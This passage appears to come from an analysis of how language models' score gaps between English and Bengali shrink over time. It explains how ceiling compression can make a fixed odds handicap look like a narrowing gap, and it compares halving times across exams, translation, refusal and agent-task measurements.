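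If a model's odds of a right answer in Bengali are always half its odds in English, the gap between its scores in the two languages falls from 13.3 points to 1 as its English score rises from 80 to 99 percent. A forecaster who saw this happen over two years would calculate that the gap halved about every six and a half months, though the ratio of the odds never changed. This effect, called ceiling compression, probably explains only part of Claude's progress, but how much can't be determined from the gap alone.

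On a harder test, the same handicap produces a gap that grows until the English score reaches about 59 percent and then shrinks. An exponential curve fitted while the gap is growing would show it widening forever. Caciolai and colleagues' results for Qwen agents look like that period of growth.

The gap also narrows at different speeds in the few other series. On the harder translations in M-GATE, OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 implies a halving time of about 17 months, nearly three times as long as for Claude's exam results. For refusals of plain harmful requests, the leading models' gap was clear in 2023 but has since fallen to zero or slightly below, so a halving time can't describe it.

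Claude Opus 4.7's average gap on agent tasks was 14 points. If that gap halved every six months, as the gap on the exam did, it would fall below one point in about 23 months. But there is only one measurement of the agent gap, so nobody yet knows whether it is shrinking.
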